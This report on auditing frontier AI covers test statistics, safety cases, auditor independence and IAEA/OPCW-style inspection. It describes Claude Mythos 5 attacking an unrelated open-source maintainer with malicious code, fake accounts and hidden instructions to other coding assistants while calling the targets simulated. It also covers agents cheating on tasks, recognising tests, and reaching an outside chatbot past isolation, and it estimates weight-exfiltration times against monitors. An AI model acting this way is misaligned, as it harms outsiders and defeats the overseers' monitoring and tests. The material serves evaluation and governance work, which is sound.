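| Trials with human volunteers | Mistaking a good test score for real help to an attacker | Months of work, and limits on what volunteers may safely attempt |

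Sandbagging is the hardest of these problems, because a model that fails on purpose may also hide its reasons. UK AISI has tested ten detection methods in what it calls an auditing game. According to Casper and Mindermann, researchers still don't know how to reliably find abilities that are rare or that a model suppresses.

### The number of clean runs

Repetition gives a failed attempt some weight. The calculation behind the 200 attempts in the self-replication example also gives a general rule for n independent trials without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which the chance of such a clean record falls to 5%:

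(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show at the same confidence that it is below one in 100,000, they need 300,000 trials without a failure. If one of n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 470,000 trials to support the same claim.

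A bound of one in 100,000 is fairly loose, since a model that carries out 10 million tasks a day could still misbehave up to 100 times a day. But testing for it would be a large project. If each trial took four hours and cost $20, 300,000 trials would cost $6 million and take 50 days with 1,000 running at once. Reading each record for ten minutes would take 50,000 hours, so the testers would have to leave most of the grading to another AI model. If the grading model missed half of the failures, the bound would double to one in 50,000.

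More seriously, the formula applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose 1% of real tasks are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails in a tenth of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 1,000, which is 100 times the certified figure, and more trials of the same kind would never reveal it. Repeating a small set of scenarios many times has the same flaw, because the trials are not independent samples of real tasks.

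Adversaries make this worse because they look for an input that works and use it repeatedly, instead of picking inputs at random. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. A low average failure rate therefore gives little assurance against such adversaries. The 3/n rule is still useful for rejecting claims that are too strong for the number of trials behind them.

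### Claude Mythos 5 and the real programmer

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. They had also deliberately given it internet access, which was their normal practice then but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

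In the worst run, Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. No real harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). During the attack, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The investigators wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake.

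Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack from just before the model submitted its code. On long tasks, software regularly condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The investigators removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator produced the internet's replies. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added information.

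After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its attack rate didn't change. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. Only a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A questionnaire is therefore a poor test of conduct. Mythos 5 gave the right answer and acted against it, and five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked when they answered that this would harm real people. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

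Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not a real person, although many human programmers keep such a file. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the investigators couldn't see how Anthropic had trained the model. But the pattern is a problem for automated graders, which may accept the model's account of why an attack was allowed. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

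### Eight models in 100 scenarios

The investigators also tested whether other models would do the same in new situations. They wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises in which attacking an outsider was possible but not permitted, and ran each exercise two to five times per model.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
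| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs put its attack rate below 0.6% by the 3/n rule. That bound was correct for the 100 scenarios tested, but it was misleading as a measure of how the model behaves elsewhere. GPT-5.5 mostly held back in those scenarios because an attack looked impractical, so it might have attacked more often if the investigators had made it easier. In the replays of the July incident, it frequently continued the attack. Those replays started with an attack already under way and counted preparation as well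 as delivery.

Opus 5.5 has a better record because it didn't attack in the replays either. Its 300 clean runs give a bound of 1%, but they cover only 100 scenarios. If the three runs of a scenario nearly always come out the same way, the effective sample is closer to 100 and the bound is closer to 3%.

### Models that know they are in a test

The more important doubt about the newer models concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs. The later Anthropic models did so much more often, and they were also the ones that rarely or never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine whether these models had become better behaved or better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that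 Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation matters more.

A model may also believe that nothing around it is real, which can distort a test in the other direction by making an attack seem harmless. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the replies from its tools were fabricated, which was true. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to count such attacks as important evidence. Their reasoning is sound, because a model that attacks whenever it thinks its surroundings are fake will sometimes attack real targets by mistake. Mythos 5 called real people simulated, and OpenAI found that a model suspected a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal work.

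If a model can tell when it is being tested, a certificate based on tests rests on a smaller sample than it appears to. Suppose a model passes 300,000 trials but recognises 99% of them as tests and behaves well for that reason. Only the other 3,000 trials are evidence of its ordinary conduct, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The testers can't simply discard the trials that the model recognised, because it may not mention its suspicion. When the investigators asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time, but it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs.

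The obvious remedy is to disguise tests better. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from those of real use. This is encouraging, but it covers a limited range of scenarios, and later models may be better at telling the difference. Small clues are also hard to remove. When UK AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment, the agent named the institute, identified a human operator, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

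Realism also conflicts with safety. The July test used the real internet, which made it realistic but also let a stranger become a target. A sealed imitation of the internet protects strangers but gives a model more chances to notice that something is missing. Testers could reduce the conflict by replaying records of real work, but they would then depend on the developer to choose and supply those records honestly.

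Nobody can certify from tests alone that a model will behave when it believes no one is watching, so an honest certificate would make a narrow claim. It could state that a particular version of the model misbehaved in fewer than a given share of trials in a described set of situations, and report how often the model appeared to recognise the test. It should lapse when the developer changes the model.

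### Comparing models on cheating

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the companies that make them, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with published results for 20 models. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

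*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, in which each model attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

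| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, and capability alone probably doesn't either. UK AISI found that every model in its own cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, and that stronger models showed no clear tendency to cheat more or less. All the models in the table faced the same tasks, so it is good evidence that developers can do much better than the worst results. A regulator could reasonably ask the makers of the last two models for an explanation, or test those models first.

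The scores are much weaker as evidence that a model complies with a red line. Each score is an average across 25 scenarios, so an agent would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If that scenario involved switching off a monitor, the average would obscure the most important result. Even if an agent never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios, and they were treated as a random sample, testers could be 95% confident only that it avoids cheating in at least about 89% of situations of this kind.

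No proposed red line forbids deleting a colleague's file, so a regulator also has to assume that small offences predict large ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes that view in its headline. The view has some experimental support. In an Anthropic study mentioned by InternetUA, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. It is much less safe to infer from a low rate of misconduct on one test that a model will behave well elsewhere. Opus 5.5 never attacked in UK AISI's runs but cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's, so its score on either test would have been a poor guide to the other. A model with a very low score may also have recognised that it was being tested.

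Publishing the ranking may improve behaviour because customers can see the ranking. It also gives developers a reason to train for whatever the tracker measures. Keeping the tasks private makes this harder, but a company could still write similar tasks and train on them. Its score might then improve faster than its models' behaviour elsewhere.

### Getting testers to agree

An agency's verdicts would carry little weight if a British team passed a model and a Chinese team failed it. Current audits can produce very different figures. Kouremetis compared three that measured cheating on hacking tasks. America's standards institute, NIST, found cheating in 0.3% of the records from one benchmark, another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes. The audits covered different models and tasks, and NIST's figure is a share of all records rather than just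 successful ones, but a diplomat who saw only the percentages could conclude that somebody was lying.

The government institutes have begun to work on common methods, though this work does not oblige any institute to accept another's result. UK AISI has tested models jointly with its American counterpart since 2024, and in July 2026 the two published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. An international exercise in 2025 covered tests of agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes' network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice.

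Institutes that all use the same tasks and tools will miss the same things. It would be safer to standardise reporting and scoring but let each team do its own elicitation. For ability tests, the agency should then use the highest valid score rather than the average, because weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. For conduct tests, it should look at the worst scenarios any team found and ask the other teams to reproduce them. Disagreement between teams would then help show how hard each had tried.

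The Singapore Consensus shows how far the experts already agree about the gaps. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as government institutes. They named these problems, among others, as unsolved:

- closing the gap between laboratory results and real use
- keeping benchmarks informative as models improve and developers learn to game them
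- making results reproducible, and testing safety in many languages
- bringing out dangerous abilities reliably, including rare or suppressed ones
- estimating the worst that a model could do
- designing tests that stay valid when a model recognises them
- setting practical thresholds for unacceptable risk

The contributors acknowledge that current tests can't show that a model lacks a particular harmful ability or behaviour, and warn that better tests of dangerous abilities may be critical within several months. An agency that opened next year would have to use roughly today's methods. It could more easily use them to stop a model that failed than to confirm that one that passed is safe.

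## Judging a developer's safety case, and the independence of the assessor

Tests alone can't show that a model will stay within a red line in real use. Developers try to address this with a safety case, a structured argument that the evidence is good enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is "safe enough", meaning it poses no unacceptable risk. Under an international agreement, the red lines would define which risks are unacceptable, and the developer would have to argue that its system stays within those lines.

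### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, which names the system, the use and the period. For example, a developer might claim: "For the next six months, while our staff use this version of model M, it will not start a copy of itself on a computer we don't control." "Our model is safe" would be too vague for an assessor to check.

The developer divides the top claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and supports each with evidence such as test results, logs, code or training records. The argument also needs assumptions, such as that staff use exactly the version that the testers examined.

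Developers can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would contain it if it tried, or that it can be relied on not to try. The first argument is the simplest to check, but it fails once a model becomes capable enough to cause the harm. The second can be assessed without knowing the model's tendencies, but it requires testers who can attack the safeguards at least as well as the model could, which gets harder as models improve. The third would permit the widest use, since a trustworthy model needs few controls. However, it has the weakest evidence, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test.

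### A worked case for the self-replication line

Suppose the developer of model M makes the top claim above and supports it in all three ways. The figures are invented.

| Line of argument | Evidence | Upper bound (95% confidence) | How an assessor attacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | No success in 200 attempts to copy itself on an imitation network without monitors | Succeeds in 1.5% of attempts | Add the internal tools that staff versions can use, allow more computing, start some attempts halfway |
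| Containment | Safeguards stopped all 30 attacks staged by the company's own team | Miss 10% of attacks | Write new attacks, look for activity that no monitor covers, time the response |
| Conduct | No attempt in 3,000 replays of staff tasks | Tries in 0.1% of tasks | Look for signs that the model recognised the replays, search real logs, examine what training rewarded |

If staff give the model a million tasks in six months, the upper bounds allow

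escapes = 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.015 × 0.1 = 1.5

Each result looks good by itself, but together they don't support a claim that there will be no escapes. The true expected number of escapes could be far lower, since the calculation uses the upper bound for every factor, but the developer has to show that it is. Lowering the calculated number to 0.01 by testing conduct alone would take 450,000 replays without an attempt.

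Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent. A capable model might try to escape only when it expected to get past the safeguards and succeed. Nearly every attempt could then work, and the evidence on conduct would be consistent with up to 1,000 escapes. An assessor therefore has to test how the sub-claims depend on one another, for example by checking whether the model can find out when a monitor is off.

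Response time is another weak point in many containment arguments. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That connection was limited, but over an ordinary one-gigabit link, a model's 400-gigabyte weights file could be copied in 53 minutes.

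OpenAI can now stop the output of a research model within 35 seconds of an order. That removes most of the delay, but more than a quarter of the file could still get out if copying went undetected for 15 minutes. An assessor who asked only whether the monitor had raised an alarm would miss this problem.

Assessors have begun to organise their work around such claims. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, proposed verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is now doing this at OpenAI, where it will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own controls or those of its successors:

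- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Detectable reasoning would support an argument from containment, while the other claims support trust in the model's conduct. Apollo's conclusion about internal use depends on how complete OpenAI's logs are, since Apollo would miss any attempt that was not recorded.

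### How OpenAI uses safety cases

OpenAI does not yet have full safety cases for its frontier training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

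On 18 November, the company described its wider process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI relies on different arguments at each stage, as 日本時事新聞 explains:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main basis for safety |
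|---|---|---|
| Research | A closed environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, internal Slack messages, source code and company infrastructure | Tests of conduct, filters and monitoring |
| Release | Many more users, tasks and environments | Tests of conduct, filters and later investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's behavior enough to rely on it alone. When staff start using the model for real work, the company gives up much of the isolation and has to rely more on the model's behavior, for which the evidence is weaker. This happens before the stage at which the account mentions outside testing of the most capable models, so a model could have access to the company's code before any outsider has examined the model.

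OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, but the company decides how much evidence is enough. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendations. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so this division of power may change. No outsider has a veto under any of these arrangements. Under a system of prior approval, the company would still write the safety case, but the agency would decide whether to accept it.

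### Levels of access

How thoroughly an assessor can attack a safety case depends on what the company lets it see.

| Access | What an assessor can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the argument is consistent | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete |
| The finished model, through an ordinary interface | Its ability and conduct just before release | Earlier versions and internal use |
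| Versions without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning | Abilities masked by refusals, and signs of deliberate failure | How the company trains and monitors the model |
| Selected internal tests and documents | Whether the company's methods support its conclusions | Material that the company didn't select |
| Staff-like presence | Code, logs, working habits and responses to alarms | Material that the company keeps from most of its own staff |

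OpenAI has offered several of these levels. For GPT-5, it gave some outside testers early versions with fewer safeguards and gave others the model's written reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, outsiders spent several weeks reviewing how the company had estimated the worst that an attacker could do with it. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. The review took far fewer resources than repeating the experiments, but the reviewers had to trust that OpenAI had run them as described.

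Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even excellent access to a finished model would have come too late to catch the Hugging Face incident. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testers can't learn about those procedures by examining the model.

### METR's three weeks inside OpenAI

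One of the deepest outside checks so far began soon after that incident. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work the system monitored, and whether an agent could disable or subvert it. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents and to the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

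METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and several new ways an agent could get around it. OpenAI's researchers and security staff received the details in a 61-page report, and METR published a shorter account on 22 October. OpenAI told METR that it had since repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the repairs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

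The findings describe the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. By November, the company said it monitored all internal use of frontier models with tools, a change it linked to the Hugging Face incident. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitors, which could test whether the expanded system works.

Rein had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year. METR (2026) reported in March that he found several new vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Because Anthropic had made its claims in writing, METR could judge whether the vulnerabilities mattered to the argument, whereas readers of a list of vulnerabilities without a safety case have to guess how serious they are.

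### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this a great idea and said his company would do the same, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

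Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, objected that independent auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies had firmed up their commitments and made them public. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected more broadly to Amodei's plans, warning that a few powerful companies from one country would write the standards for everybody, which would further concentrate power.

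OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, will help monitor and debug training. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

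The terms support Tabassi's objection. Transluce gets a handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests, many records of past runs, and safety-case documents. It may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily, but agreed that the programme didn't meet the pledge.

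By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

Company-controlled access can still produce useful evidence. METR found flaws serious enough that OpenAI repaired them, and the company had no obvious interest in exaggerating its own weaknesses. A favourable report deserves less weight, because a company can steer assessors away from evidence that would have changed their conclusions.

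Apollo and Transluce may at least tell the public how restrictions affected their conclusions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem, and that it would refuse a relevant request 60% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it weren't. A refusal then raises the chance of a hidden problem to 60%. An agency wouldn't need to estimate these figures, because it could treat any sub-claim that depends on the refused material as unproven.

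The findings of a six-week visit also go out of date quickly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. The assessment would start with the developer's monitoring of its internal agents, its controls on what they can access, and its models' alignment. OpenAI's pilots touch on some of this, but as separate projects with end dates.

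### Assurance levels

The word "audited" could describe a week of reading documents or years of unrestricted inspection. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale to distinguish between them. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information.

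The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest consists of audits of particular systems over a limited time, in which auditors take much of the company's information on trust. Higher levels require broader access and stronger evidence, and cost more. At the highest level, verification is continuous and would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive its auditors.

Brundage and colleagues consider the highest level not yet feasible. An auditor at that level can't assume that the logs are complete, that the model it is shown is the one in use, or that employees are free to speak. Technical checks would have to replace much of that trust, and so far they exist only as designs and small pilots.

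METR's review had unusually deep access, but it belongs near the bottom of this scale because it was short and depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A review at that level may be enough to help a willing company find its mistakes. An agreement between rival states would need reviews close to the top level, since a government might help its own company deceive the auditors. Until reviews reach that level, an agency should state the level of assurance beside every verdict, so that nobody mistakes a cooperative review for one that can withstand cheating.

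### Tests of independence

Honest and expert assessors can still depend on the company they assess. The terms of their work are a better guide to their independence than their reputation is.

| Question | OpenAI's terms in 2025 | Transluce's pilot | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | OpenAI offers payment that never depends on the results, and some assessors decline it | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | All developers pay into a common fund |
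| Who chooses the assessor? | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | The agency, by lot among qualified teams |
| Who decides on access? | OpenAI | OpenAI, but Transluce reports what it asked for and what OpenAI refused | Rules that apply to every developer |
| Who may publish? | The assessor, with OpenAI's written approval | Transluce, which controls the text, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models | The assessor, with an outside referee for disputes about secrets |

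Publication terms have improved since 2025, when the contracts that OpenAI excerpted treated even the assessor's own work as the company's confidential information. Some redaction is reasonable, because a full report could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. In August, after its team had spent six days at OpenAI, METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how far they can rely on the report, and it reveals no secrets.

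The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because the main actor in the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will see only the results for released models.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI influence over whether Apollo can publish evidence that may exist only in people's memories. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

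A company can also weaken a report by delaying it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use, as long as the contract sets a deadline.

Independence also depends on who can dismiss the assessor. A company rarely needs to fire an assessor, because it can decline to invite them back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, so OpenAI could still limit or abandon it after seeing the first report. A fixed term of several years, with dismissal only for stated reasons such as a security breach, would reduce the pressure this puts on assessors.

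An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has a similar conflict, since they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. An evaluation firm also has a conflict if its client might buy it, because it then has more at stake than its fee. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to Mowshowitz.

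In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

The economists then ran a two-year trial with 473 factories. They chose about half at random, and for these they assigned auditors by lot, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

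The trial introduced these changes together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. A central fund and repeat checks would be fairly easy to copy in AI. Paying for accuracy would be riskier, because two expert teams can honestly disagree about a model, and assessors might learn to report what they expect the next team to find.

Assigning assessors by lot requires a large pool of them, but few organisations can do this work today. Common standards could help new ones qualify. OpenAI has announced support for two California bills that might contribute, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

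## Designing the agency: members, votes, inspectors and secrets

Somebody has to run a lottery that assigns assessors, collect the fees and insist on access, and between rival states only an international body could do this. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former UN human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for eight years. Most designs for an international AI agency borrow from the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Neither inspectorate can halt a state's programme, so an agency with pause powers would need more authority than either has.

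### What the IAEA can do

The IAEA's right to inspect comes from agreements with individual states. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, every member without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, and inspectors check the accounts against what they measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

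Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then have 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109 kg, either 1 kg has gone missing or the measurements are slightly off. The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kg.

This system focuses on declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional second agreement that more than 140 states have brought into force. It gives inspectors more information about a state's nuclear research and industry, and lets them visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for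 another building on a site they are already inspecting.

In recent years the IAEA has spent roughly €150 million a year on safeguards and made about 3,000 inspections and other field visits annually. That is about €50,000 per visit, including the laboratories, cameras and analysts that support the visits.

IAEA inspectors who find a violation report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board decides most matters by simple majority, and no state has a veto. It can call on the offender to comply, withdraw IAEA assistance, recommend that the General Conference of all member states suspend the offender's membership rights, and refer the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

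The process can be slow. Iran's secret nuclear programme came to light in 2002, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts. The Board referred the case to the Security Council only in February 2006, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A leading AI company today would release several generations of models in the time between discovery and referral.

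### Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty

The OPCW has 193 member states, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*. Its treaty contains a stronger right of entry, under which any member may demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 states, vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

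The accused state has no right to refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate limits on what the inspectors see, such as covering equipment or letting them enter only a random selection of rooms. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them onto the site.

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The risks of accusing another state probably explain this better than deterrence does. The accused may retaliate with a demand of its own, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and helps a guilty state look innocent. The threat of inspection did not deter Syria. OPCW investigators, working through special missions, concluded that the Syrian air force carried out several chemical attacks after the country joined the treaty in 2013, and even then no member requested a challenge inspection.

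An AI agency could choose some sites for short-notice visits at random, so that a visit would not imply an accusation. Letting its staff request inspections would also spare a small state from having to accuse a powerful one.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds, and where it fails

The comparison works best for hardware. AI chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive, come from a few suppliers and are kept in large buildings. The accounting equation also applies to them, because a chip that leaves one site must either arrive at another or be recorded as destroyed.

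The NPT's political bargain may also work for AI. A MIRI researcher's talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes the NPT as a deal in which the nuclear powers keep their weapons and other states give up the chance to acquire them in return for the right to use nuclear power. An AI agreement could similarly offer its members computing power for permitted uses.

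The equation fails for models because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing from the closing stock. Inspectors also have no equivalent of the 8 kg. The danger of a given amount of plutonium stays the same over the decades, but the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, and two models trained with the same number of FLOP can have very different abilities.

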